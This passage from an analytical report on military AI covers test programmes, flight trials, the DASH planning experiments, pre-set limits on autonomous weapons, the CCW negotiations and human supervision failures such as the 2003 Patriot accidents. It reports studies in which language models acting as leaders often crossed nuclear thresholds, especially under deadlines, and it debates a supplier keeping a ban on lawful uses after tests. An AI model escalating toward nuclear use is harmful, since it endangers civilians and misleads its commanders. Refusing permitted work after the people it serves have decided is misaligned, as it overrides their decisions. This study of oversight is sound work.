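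Regression tests run each new version of a system on a stored set of old cases. They take little effort and catch many accidental losses of ability, but an average can hide a serious loss. Suppose the old version is right on 9,500 of 10,000 stored images, including 45 of 50 ambulances, and the new version is right on 9,600, including only 20 of the ambulances. The new version should fail the test despite its higher total. The stored set also cannot contain a kind of object that nobody has met yet, and developers who use it for every update will gradually tune their models to it.

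Finally, some people propose continuous review, in which lawyers and engineers monitor the weapon throughout its service. The directive already requires monitoring for changes in the environment, the data inputs and the way units use the weapon. Continuous review needs fixed triggers, such as a new target type or a specified drop in accuracy, because a lawyer who has to approve changes every hour will soon stop reading them. For target recognition, the best arrangement is probably to freeze each version, run regression tests before releasing it, and repeat the legal review when a trigger occurs. Armed forces should avoid online learning of target recognition, which does not fit this arrangement.

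### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft and accept commands from experimental software. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 for the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In the final month, it fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The X-62A had safety pilots aboard, and its software had limits intended to prevent collisions and dangerous manoeuvres. The War Zone reports that the machine-learning agents did not violate the training rules.

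Officials refused to disclose whether the AI or the human pilot won the dogfight. According to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), the programme's manager said the purpose was to show that AI agents could be tested safely, and acknowledged that gaps remained between simulation and flight.

The 21 flights tested different versions of the system. Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, and the U.S. Air Force counts over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across the programme. The crew could also switch between versions of an agent in the air. This was a good way to develop software quickly, but each change made the earlier flights weaker evidence of reliability. The president of Shield AI, one of the companies involved, has said that its fighter pilot software wins 99.9 per cent of engagements. Measuring a win rate that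 precisely takes at least a thousand or so engagements, so most of them were presumably simulated.

A 2025 project called Have Remy tested more directly whether skills learned in simulation work in flight. Lockheed Martin and students at the Test Pilot School trained dozens of agents to evade missiles. They randomised the conditions in the early simulations, hoping that the real aircraft's behaviour would fall within the range the agents had practised. The best agents advanced to more realistic simulators, and at least five went on to evade simulated missiles in about half a dozen live flights. Participants quoted in Aerospace America agreed that the method had worked. Randomisation is a sensible response to distribution shift, but it prepares agents only for variation in the conditions that engineers thought to vary.

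The agents mostly flew as the pilots expected. But once, an agent turning left banked right and pushed the nose outward, which left the crew floating out of their seats. A human pilot probably would not have done this, and it is unclear whether it was a clever evasion or an unnecessary one. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and calls the transfer from simulation robust. If the points were split evenly among five agents, each had about 20. Even with no failures in 20 trials, an agent's true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

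In April 2026 an Air Force AI agent on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Even if all 27 had succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10.5 per cent. The main advance was that the agent had to handle real infrared data, which contains noise that a simulator may leave out.

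A newer DARPA programme, AI Reinforcements, is moving from single dogfights to multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range. Aerospace America reports that an agent flew one of the programme's modified F-16s for the first time in July 2026, after a test pilot had taken off and handed over control. DARPA quotes Valpiani, who now manages the programme, as saying that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI in the confusion of modern war.

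Flights like these are strong evidence that learned software can control a fast jet, with real aerodynamics and delays, and stay within safety limits under supervision. They are much weaker evidence about how it would perform in combat, because an opponent in a mock dogfight follows safety rules and has no reason to risk death or spend months finding inputs that fool the software. The trials also did not test whether the software could tell an airliner from a bomber.

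### Human and machine plans in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force ran three experiments in 2025, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to test software that helps officers manage a battle. They are among the few public comparisons of courses of action produced by humans and by machines.

The second experiment, in the summer, concerned choosing a weapon for an identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team built tools in two weeks, and crews using the tools competed with crews without them. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an Air Force public-affairs article by Henley, reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two of the tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations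 were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would supposedly have raised this above 90 per cent.

Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force in the team behind the experiments, gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software took about 8 seconds to produce 10 plans, while people took 16 minutes to produce 3, but not all of the software's plans were viable. It might, for example, propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. Speed can also create work for the staff. If a tool produces 300 solutions per problem and 70 per cent are valid, staff have to find the 90 that are not.

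In the third experiment, in September, American, Canadian and British personnel and the software tools worked on complete courses of action, including how to reroute aircraft from a damaged base and how to protect a drifting ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the best tool took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of its plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard.

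The conditions favoured the software. The experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that the organisers deliberately gave the human planners stressful problems outside their normal training. Most had experience of air operations but also had to plan for the sea, space and cyberspace. Everyone received about 20 pages of new material, and the human planners forgot some of it. The company with the best tool had converted every spreadsheet and narrative into a form its software could process. The comparison did not include the time this preparation would take in a real crisis.

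The 97 per cent is also the best tool's score, and Henley's article does not give the number of plans it is based on. If it was 97 out of 100, a true rate as low as about 91.5 per cent would be plausible, even without allowing for the luck involved in coming first. A more serious problem is that the simulation did not fully include weather, and staff added events such as airfield closures by hand. Cloud had caused bad plans in the previous experiment, so the 97 per cent is poor evidence that the developers have solved that problem. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

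Later experiments have been harder in some ways. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed while crews were working, which is a good test of how a system handles unforeseen situations. In May 2026 the Air Force connected one tool that identified objects, another that matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third that drafted plans. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that early trends showed much faster decisions but that analysis was continuing. Error rates will matter more here because mistakes can pass from one tool to the next. If each tool is right 97 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right about 91 per cent of the time.

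The DASH experiments support the claim that software can produce plausible plans much faster than people under time pressure. They do not show that the plans would work against an enemy, because experts judged the plans and nobody carried them out.

### Language models in simulated crises

Crisis simulations test choices in which the danger is misjudging the other side. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally, a random "accident" replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell it was an accident.

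Each model played a leader 14 times, counting games against itself twice. Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 12 of these, Gemini 3 Flash in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Full nuclear war was rare, and in both cases involving GPT-5.2 an accident had escalated a lesser nuclear option to that level.

The effect of deadlines is the result that matters most for testing. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in one of six appearances in games without a deadline and in all eight appearances in games with one. A tester who had used only games without deadlines would have judged the model restrained, although its parameters were the same throughout. The deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the storyline.

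*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger and simpler test. It put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced 380,560 answers. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of these questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this variation was to be expected, because the order of the options changed at random between runs and the models' settings allowed some randomness. An officer who asked such a model once still could not tell whether the answer was typical.

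A model that answers consistently is not necessarily safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. Across the models, 31 per cent of answers included a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the model was advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when it was advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

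GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, with very different results. In the benchmark, every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of escalation answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn, it would use nuclear weapons in about 28 per cent of games. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in 64 per cent of its games. The comparison is rough because the scenarios and options differed, but it suggests that answers to single questions are a poor guide to what happens when two sides keep responding to each other.

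Both studies can help find conditions under which a model's advice changes, but they do not forecast what would happen in a real crisis. The scenarios had no allies to consult, no staff to object and no way to ask for more intelligence, and a model may treat a scenario as a game. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot establish whether people would have been more consistent or more restrained. The results apply to the versions tested, and an armed force would have to test its own configuration, including the instructions, documents and tools it gives the model.

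### Signs of an inadequate test programme

An assessor who sees any of these signs should ask for more evidence before accepting the developer's conclusions.

- The developer reports a success rate without the number of trials, or adds together trials of different software versions.
- Engineers fixed a fault during the tests and kept counting from the old total.
- Half the vehicles in the test set are military, and nobody has recalculated the share of correct flags for the roads where a unit will use the system.
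- The team that chose the training data also chose the test data, so both may lack the same conditions.
- The simulated enemy follows a script. Nobody has had the time, money and access to try to fool the system.
- The developer tested the recogniser, the planner and the controller separately, but not the assembled weapon.
- Testers counted completed missions but never gave the system a case in which the right response was to stop or ask for help.
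- Nobody set a pass mark before the trials, or the developer reports only the best tool or the best run.
- Conditions that were too difficult to include, such as cloud, darkness or crowds, are also missing from the list of conditions in which commanders may not use the system.
- The legal review names the product but not the software version, and no one has decided which changes would require another review.

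## Setting limits before a system is switched on

When a crew switches on a Harpy and sends it to search, the crew in effect approves, in a single decision, every strike that the weapon's settings allow. People therefore exercise most of their choice through those settings.

The settings also affect how many mistakes the weapon makes. Tests can establish a recogniser's error rate, but the number of errors in use also depends on how many objects it examines. Suppose a munition searching for army lorries mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for them, and there are two civilian vehicles per square kilometre. If it searches 50 square kilometres, it examines 100 civilian vehicles and has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false match. If the same munition searches 10 square kilometres, it examines 20 and the chance falls to 18 per cent. These figures assume that errors are independent, which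 may not hold if, for example, fresh snow changes the appearance of many vehicles at once.

### What people can fix in advance

Governments discuss lethal autonomous weapons in an expert group under the CCW. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), lists most of the limits that people can set before activation: types of target, duration, area, number of engagements, ways to deactivate the weapon, and what the weapon may change by itself. The group later changed the text, so the draft is a guide to the options, not to what states finally agreed.

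One possible limit is on the type of target. The ICRC (2026) recommends restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and air-defence radars. The law also allows attacks on ordinary objects that become military objectives through their location, purpose or use, such as a school where soldiers are sleeping. A camera can rarely establish how people are using a building, and the use may change overnight. The ICRC's restriction would rule out autonomous attacks on such buildings. It would not make recognition more accurate, because the software would still have to distinguish tanks from other objects.

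A smaller area contains fewer objects to examine and gives staff a realistic chance of checking it for hospitals, roads and friendly units before launch. The weapon must also be able to determine its own position, because a drone that has lost GPS to jamming may cross the boundary without detecting the crossing.

Duration matters because a commander's information goes out of date and new people and vehicles arrive. If another 30 civilian vehicles drive into the 10-square-kilometre area above every hour, the munition will have examined 80 after two hours, and the chance of a false match will have risen to 55 per cent, even though the area is the same size.

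A cap on the number of engagements limits the harm if the recogniser is badly wrong, although it does not improve accuracy. An expendable munition has a built-in cap of one. A swarm of 50 has a cap of 50 unless somebody sets a lower one. A low cap also requires a person to look at the first results before the rest of the swarm can attack.

Commanders can limit the risk to civilians in two ways. They can choose a place and time where they have good reason to expect no civilians, such as a stretch of open sea, or they can program the weapon to abort if it detects people near the target. The second option adds another recognition task, with its own errors. A drone can track time very reliably and its position fairly reliably, but it detects civilians poorly, so a limit on time or area is usually more useful than an instruction to abort when people are detected.

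Abort conditions need a default for when nobody can respond. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires systems to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A system that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. If jamming blocks that input, the system can only end the engagement, so developers have to make that the default. The GGE on LAWS draft is looser because it calls for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction. A developer could comply with a timer alone, and the crew would then be unable to recall the system.

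The last limit concerns learning. Under the same draft, a weapon must not significantly change its mission parameters without a person's involvement, "including through real-time machine learning". This would stop a weapon from adding lorries to a target list that contains only tanks. But it may not stop the recogniser from gradually learning to classify tractors as tanks, because the list itself would not change. A better rule would also cover changes to the recogniser, most simply by freezing it for the whole mission.

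### A tank formation that scatters

Tan's swarm example, introduced earlier, shows how these limits interact. A reconnaissance aircraft sights the tanks, but they scatter in the 20 minutes before the drones arrive.

Suppose six tanks can each travel at 30 kilometres an hour, and the surrounding country holds one other tank of the same model for every 20 square kilometres. Both sides may use that model. If the six spread evenly over all the ground they could have reached, the area they cover grows with the square of the time, and so does the number of other tanks in it.

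| Time since the sighting | Area the six tanks could have reached | Other tanks expected in it | Chance that a matching tank is one of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 km² | 1.0 | 86% |
| 10 minutes | 79 km² | 3.9 | 60% |
| 20 minutes | 314 km² | 15.7 | 28% |

If twelve drones each hit a different matching tank after 20 minutes, they would on average destroy about three of the original six and nine others. A cap of six engagements would halve both numbers, but each strike would still have a 28 per cent chance of hitting one of the original six. A tight area limit has a similar effect. Within 2 kilometres of the original sighting, the drones would find on average less than one matching tank, and it would still probably be the wrong one. Only the time limit improves the odds that a struck tank is one the commander chose. A limit of ten minutes would have cancelled this attack before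 the drones arrived, unless somebody selected the tanks again.

The commander's decision clearly covers a tank that the reconnaissance aircraft has kept in view throughout, if the aircraft passes the tank's new position to the swarm. It does not cover another tank that looks the same. That tank may belong to the enemy, and attacking it may be lawful, but nobody has chosen it as a target. Of these limits, only the time limit made the swarm less likely to attack a tank from the commander's own side by mistake.

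The case is harder when one of the original six tanks, tracked the whole way, has stopped beside a farmhouse with a family in the yard. The commander chose this tank, but judged the likely civilian harm for a formation in open country, so the decision no longer fits the circumstances. Restricting attacks to ground that staff had checked, or requiring new approval if a tank enters a village, would deal with this problem in a way that a perfect record of the tank's identity would not.

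The commander could have given a wider order at the start, to attack any tank of that model within the whole circle for the next hour. That order would have covered the unfamiliar tanks too. But the commander would have needed to know much more, above all that no friendly tanks were in the circle, and the swarm would have been an autonomous weapon under US policy.

Negotiators in Geneva faced the same problem in September 2026. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair of the expert group recorded the understanding that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. A weapon that instead picks its targets from a class remains within the group's description of an autonomous weapon. One delegation objected to adding a reference to the moment of engagement, arguing that what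 matters is who determined the target (United Nations transcript). That argument holds for the tank in continuous view, but delay matters once the aircraft loses the tanks, because the swarm can no longer identify the ones the person determined.

### Judgment, control and prohibition

The US directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Besides the rules on time and area, the US Department of Defense requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

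An autonomous weapon also needs approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must agree, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the same officials must agree, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The fairly narrow exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming, and supervised defences that engage objects to protect bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles. For bases and crewed platforms, the attack must be too sudden or too large for people to handle alone. The Phalanx is exempt as a defence of this kind, but a swarm that hunts for scattered tanks is not, because it is attacking.

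Human Rights Watch, in its analysis of the 2023 text, objects that nobody has defined an "appropriate" level or said who determines it. Officials can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". It is hard to judge how strict that review is, because its results are not public. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet required it, and in 2023 an official would not comment on individual systems.

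"Meaningful human control" is the main rival standard. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without it, and to regulate the rest so that people keep it. The organisation prefers "control" to "judgment" because control includes the physical act of preventing harm as well as the mental one. In the swarm example, a commander who studies the map carefully and then launches drones that nobody can recall has exercised judgment but probably does not have control. When the Pentagon dropped some references to "control" from its directive in 2023, an official said the word had raised questions about how it differed from judgment. "Meaningful" is also no easier to measure than "appropriate", and a government could call almost any supervised weapon meaningfully controlled.

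The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes prohibitions that depend less on adjectives. Its 2021 position would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, a proposal the ICRC repeated in August 2026 for weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". The ban on targeting people would be much easier to apply, because an inspector can ask whether people are on a weapon's target list, whereas two engineers may disagree about whether a trained recogniser is predictable enough. Neither ban would automatically stop the swarm, since a tank is an object even with a crew inside, but the ban on unpredictable weapons might apply if nobody could say which tanks the swarm was likely to hit.

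US policy also distinguishes between weapons that target objects and weapons that target people, but it uses the distinction to relax its review of some defensive systems. A weapon that targets people can go into service if senior officials approve it.

### Flexible and firm wording

Supporters of flexible wording make a good practical argument that a rule suited to one situation will fail in another. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while a planner may have a day to study a fixed radar site. As Tan notes, the United States told the UN in 2016 that it had deliberately left "appropriate" vague because the right level of judgment changes with the setting. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that its drafters wanted a text that could adapt to new technology. Flexible wording can also keep reluctant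 states in the talks. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that a "ban or bust" debate may hide points on which governments already agree.

Nobody can clearly fail a flexible standard. If the swarm hits nine tanks that nobody selected, its owner can still claim that the level of judgment was appropriate for a fast-moving battle. Firm wording helps other states and the force's own lawyers identify a breach. It also helps an operator who wants to refuse a launch, because a ten-minute limit is easier to defend to an impatient superior than a feeling that the judgment was inadequate.

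Negotiators would disagree much less if they separated the duty to set limits from the question of what those limits should be. A treaty could not sensibly prescribe ten minutes for every target, but it could require a person to set and record limits on targets, area, duration and number of engagements before each activation, and require the weapon to stop when it reaches any of them. Commanders would keep the flexibility they need, and investigators could check whether the weapon stayed within the recorded limits. These requirements would not be enough for weapons that target people. A firm ban is more suitable there because the main objection is to a machine choosing whom to attack.

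### The Geneva talks

The CCW expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature, which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), just over 40 states supported the draft as a basis for negotiations at the start of the March 2026 session, and more than 70 did by the end of that week.

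On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the adopted description of such a weapon, which depends on what the system "is capable of" doing. An armed force therefore cannot take a weapon outside the description merely by ordering crews not to use its autonomous mode.

The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told delegates the following week that the report contains prohibitions, a requirement for control and human judgment, and measures on risk and accountability (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The word order in "control and human judgment" was a compromise. Human Rights Watch had urged states to attach "human" to both nouns (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). Greece also preferred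 the earlier wording, but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise control (United Nations transcript).

Larger changes came on the last day. Tan Jingjing's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, summarises a Washington Post investigation. US and Russian diplomats reportedly got negotiators to delete requirements that systems behave predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that people review targets identified by AI before a strike. The two countries reportedly each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays the same investigation, so it adds no independent support. Austria did provide independent support when it complained on the record that a few delegations, which it did not name,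 had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

The American position is odd in one respect, because the Pentagon's directive already requires AI in weapons to be reliable and rigorously tested. Washington may object less to such requirements than to accepting them internationally. It was also revising the directive at the time, so it may have wanted to avoid committing itself.

Even the softened text drew reservations. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey said that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase (United Nations transcript). Human Rights Watch regretted the report's omissions but considered it a sufficient basis for a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

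In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol, which would bind the states that joined it (Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Jurist reports that by the middle of the Review Conference in November, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That count includes states that had not committed to supporting an instrument, but Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, also describes an overwhelming majority for a binding treaty. A majority was not enough, because the convention has 128 parties and works by consensus.

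*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a pro-treaty newsletter, describes how the wording changed during the final night. The proposed "protocol" had already become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the screen showed a text to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument by consensus, and states will decide its legal force only after it is drafted.

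Russia had said in September that existing humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that it expected such weapons to reduce the harm of war. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose the form (United Nations transcript). The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist.

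The law already applies, and hardly anyone in Geneva disputes this. But it does not settle the question about the scattered tanks, because it requires a commander to take feasible precautions without specifying how old a sighting may be. Two careful commanders could choose very different limits. Voluntary norms might narrow that difference among willing states, but they would do little about a state that benefits from ignoring them.

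The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a binding instrument, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the outcome "an empty agreement". The Swiss are partly right, because the group now has to draft an instrument rather than elements of one, but Russia and the United States can each veto the result. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. A treaty made elsewhere could have firmer limits, but it would probably begin without some of the states that build the most advanced weapons.

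### A limit set by a supplier

A software company can also limit a weapon before anyone switches it on, through its contract or the product itself. In its dispute with the Pentagon, described earlier, Anthropic tried to do this by keeping its safeguard on fully autonomous weapons instead of accepting "any lawful use".

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a government and courts can try an officer, but neither can do much about a company's terms of use. A force that relies on several suppliers could also face different rules for each, and discover in the middle of an operation that one of its tools will not perform a lawful task. In June, a Defense Department official made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in general, telling NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".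 The official added that a human operator has always been in the loop when the department uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this, however. If it did, a supplier's ban on fully autonomous weapons would do little to restrict the Pentagon.

Anthropic's refusal can be defended on the ground that a lawful use may still be unsuitable. Few outsiders know as much as the developer about how a model fails, and the state's own standard does not define "appropriate" and allows officials to waive the review. A company that believes its model is unfit to select targets therefore has good reason to say so before the sale, much as an engine maker may refuse to certify an engine for an aircraft it was not built for. This argument is strongest when it concerns a particular version of a model. It is weaker if the company keeps the ban after tests show that the model performs well,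 because the objection is then moral, and the Pentagon can fairly reply that legislators should set moral limits on weapons.

The ban on fully autonomous weapons also did not cover attacks that people approved, however quickly they approved them. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, and the ban did not apply to these if people approved them. A supplier also cannot check whether a customer is keeping to the limit if it cannot see how the customer uses its model. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike on an Iranian school.

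A contract also binds only one supplier, and the armed forces can look for another, whereas legislation would bind them whichever model they bought. The Senate's defence bill, which had not reached the floor when NOTUS described it in June, would forbid the military from using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. It would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the bill does not explain.

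## Supervising a system while it operates

Limits set in advance cannot cover everything that happens while a system is running, so armed forces also rely on people who watch it and can refuse or stop an attack. Some supervisors approve every strike, while others step in only when something looks wrong. In either case, a person can be formally in charge but have almost no influence on what the system does.

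### What a supervisor needs

Suppose software proposes a strike on a building that it lists as a weapons store, and an officer has to approve or refuse. The officer needs some information from another source. If the screen shows only the record behind the proposal, the officer can check that the software read the record correctly, but not that the record is true. A recent photograph, or a call to somebody who has seen the building, would let the officer check the record itself.

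The officer also has to understand the software well enough to know how it tends to fail. A label such as "92 per cent confidence" might be the share of past proposals that were right, or it might be a raw network score, which can be very high even for a kind of object that was not in the training data. The controls matter too, because an officer who does not know which mode the system is in may start an attack by accident.

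If a proper check takes 20 minutes, one officer can complete 24 in an eight-hour shift. If the software proposes 60 attacks in that time, 36 are left over. Holding them until they can be checked keeps the officer in control but slows the force's attacks. If they go ahead unchecked, the software has in effect made those decisions. The officer could also get through all 60 by spending eight minutes on each, which would look better in the log but leave every check incomplete.

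A supervisor needs alternatives to approving a proposed strike, such as waiting, ordering another reconnaissance flight or choosing a smaller weapon. Someone whose only options are to fire or to risk being hit will usually fire. Regulations can also give supervisors an authority to refuse that they lack in practice. If superiors count approved strikes and question every refusal, officers soon learn that they are expected to approve.

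Having more of one of these things does not make up for lacking another. For example, an officer with an out-of-date record will be just as wrong after studying it for another hour.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with such systems as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

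Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in air that it shares with friendly aircraft, so mistaken identity is a far greater danger. In 1984, the Army told units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Hawley thinks the Army came out of the war with far too much confidence in automatic mode.

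On the night of 22 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The aircraft also failed to answer the battery's electronic identification query, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

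The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, had about one minute to decide, and fired. Their missile hit an RAF aircraft and killed both men on board, whom the RAF names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The British inquiry found that the crew had complied with the rules for self-defence. If they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture that might have identified the Tornado as friendly. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

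The Ministry of Defence lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. In its account, people launched the missile. The British inquiry considered the crew fully trained, while FlightGlobal, which also drew on a US Central Command report, called them newly trained. Both descriptions could be accurate if the crew had just finished a course that did not cover the problem they faced.

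After this accident, commanders wanted another check before any shot. They put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. A tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. In automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at once. The Patriot missile's own seeker found no ballistic missile, and the Patriot hit a US Navy F-18 instead. It killed the pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register (2004)).

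The human check that commanders added after the first accident triggered the second. The director had the authority to hold fire and was trying to be careful, but either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure.

Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's air-defence chief, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that he also worried about "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley, who worked on the resulting assessment, concluded that people are very bad at this kind of monitoring. Their attention drops when nothing happens for hours, and when something does happen, they have to work out the whole situation before they can intervene sensibly. Training built on rote drills made this worse because crews learned procedures but had little practice in questioning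 what the screen showed.

Air-defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the phrase. In Hawley's experience, developers and users treated a "warm body" at the controls as enough. He now regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in practice. Hawley warned the Army about this in 1992, so he has some interest in being proved right. But the British inquiry reached similar conclusions about training and trust.

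*Machine Failing* (2024) traces part of the cause to how armed forces buy and develop software. The overly broad missile criteria fit that account well, because greater alertness in the control station would not have narrowed them.

Patriot applied rules that people had written long before, and did not learn or compose plans. Those rules alone left the crew one minute to make a judgment using a misleading symbol. A ban on machine learning in weapons would therefore not have prevented either accident.

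### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that it can persist even when people have contradictory information in front of them.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting, a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which the aircraft was partly or fully obscured and they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify it. In most of these rounds, they gave an answer, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The advice was correct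 or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. If the advice was right half the time, no better than chance, it disagreed with the first answer in half of those rounds, however skilled the participant was. If participants switched only after a disagreement, they switched in about 46 per cent of the rounds where the advice disagreed with them.

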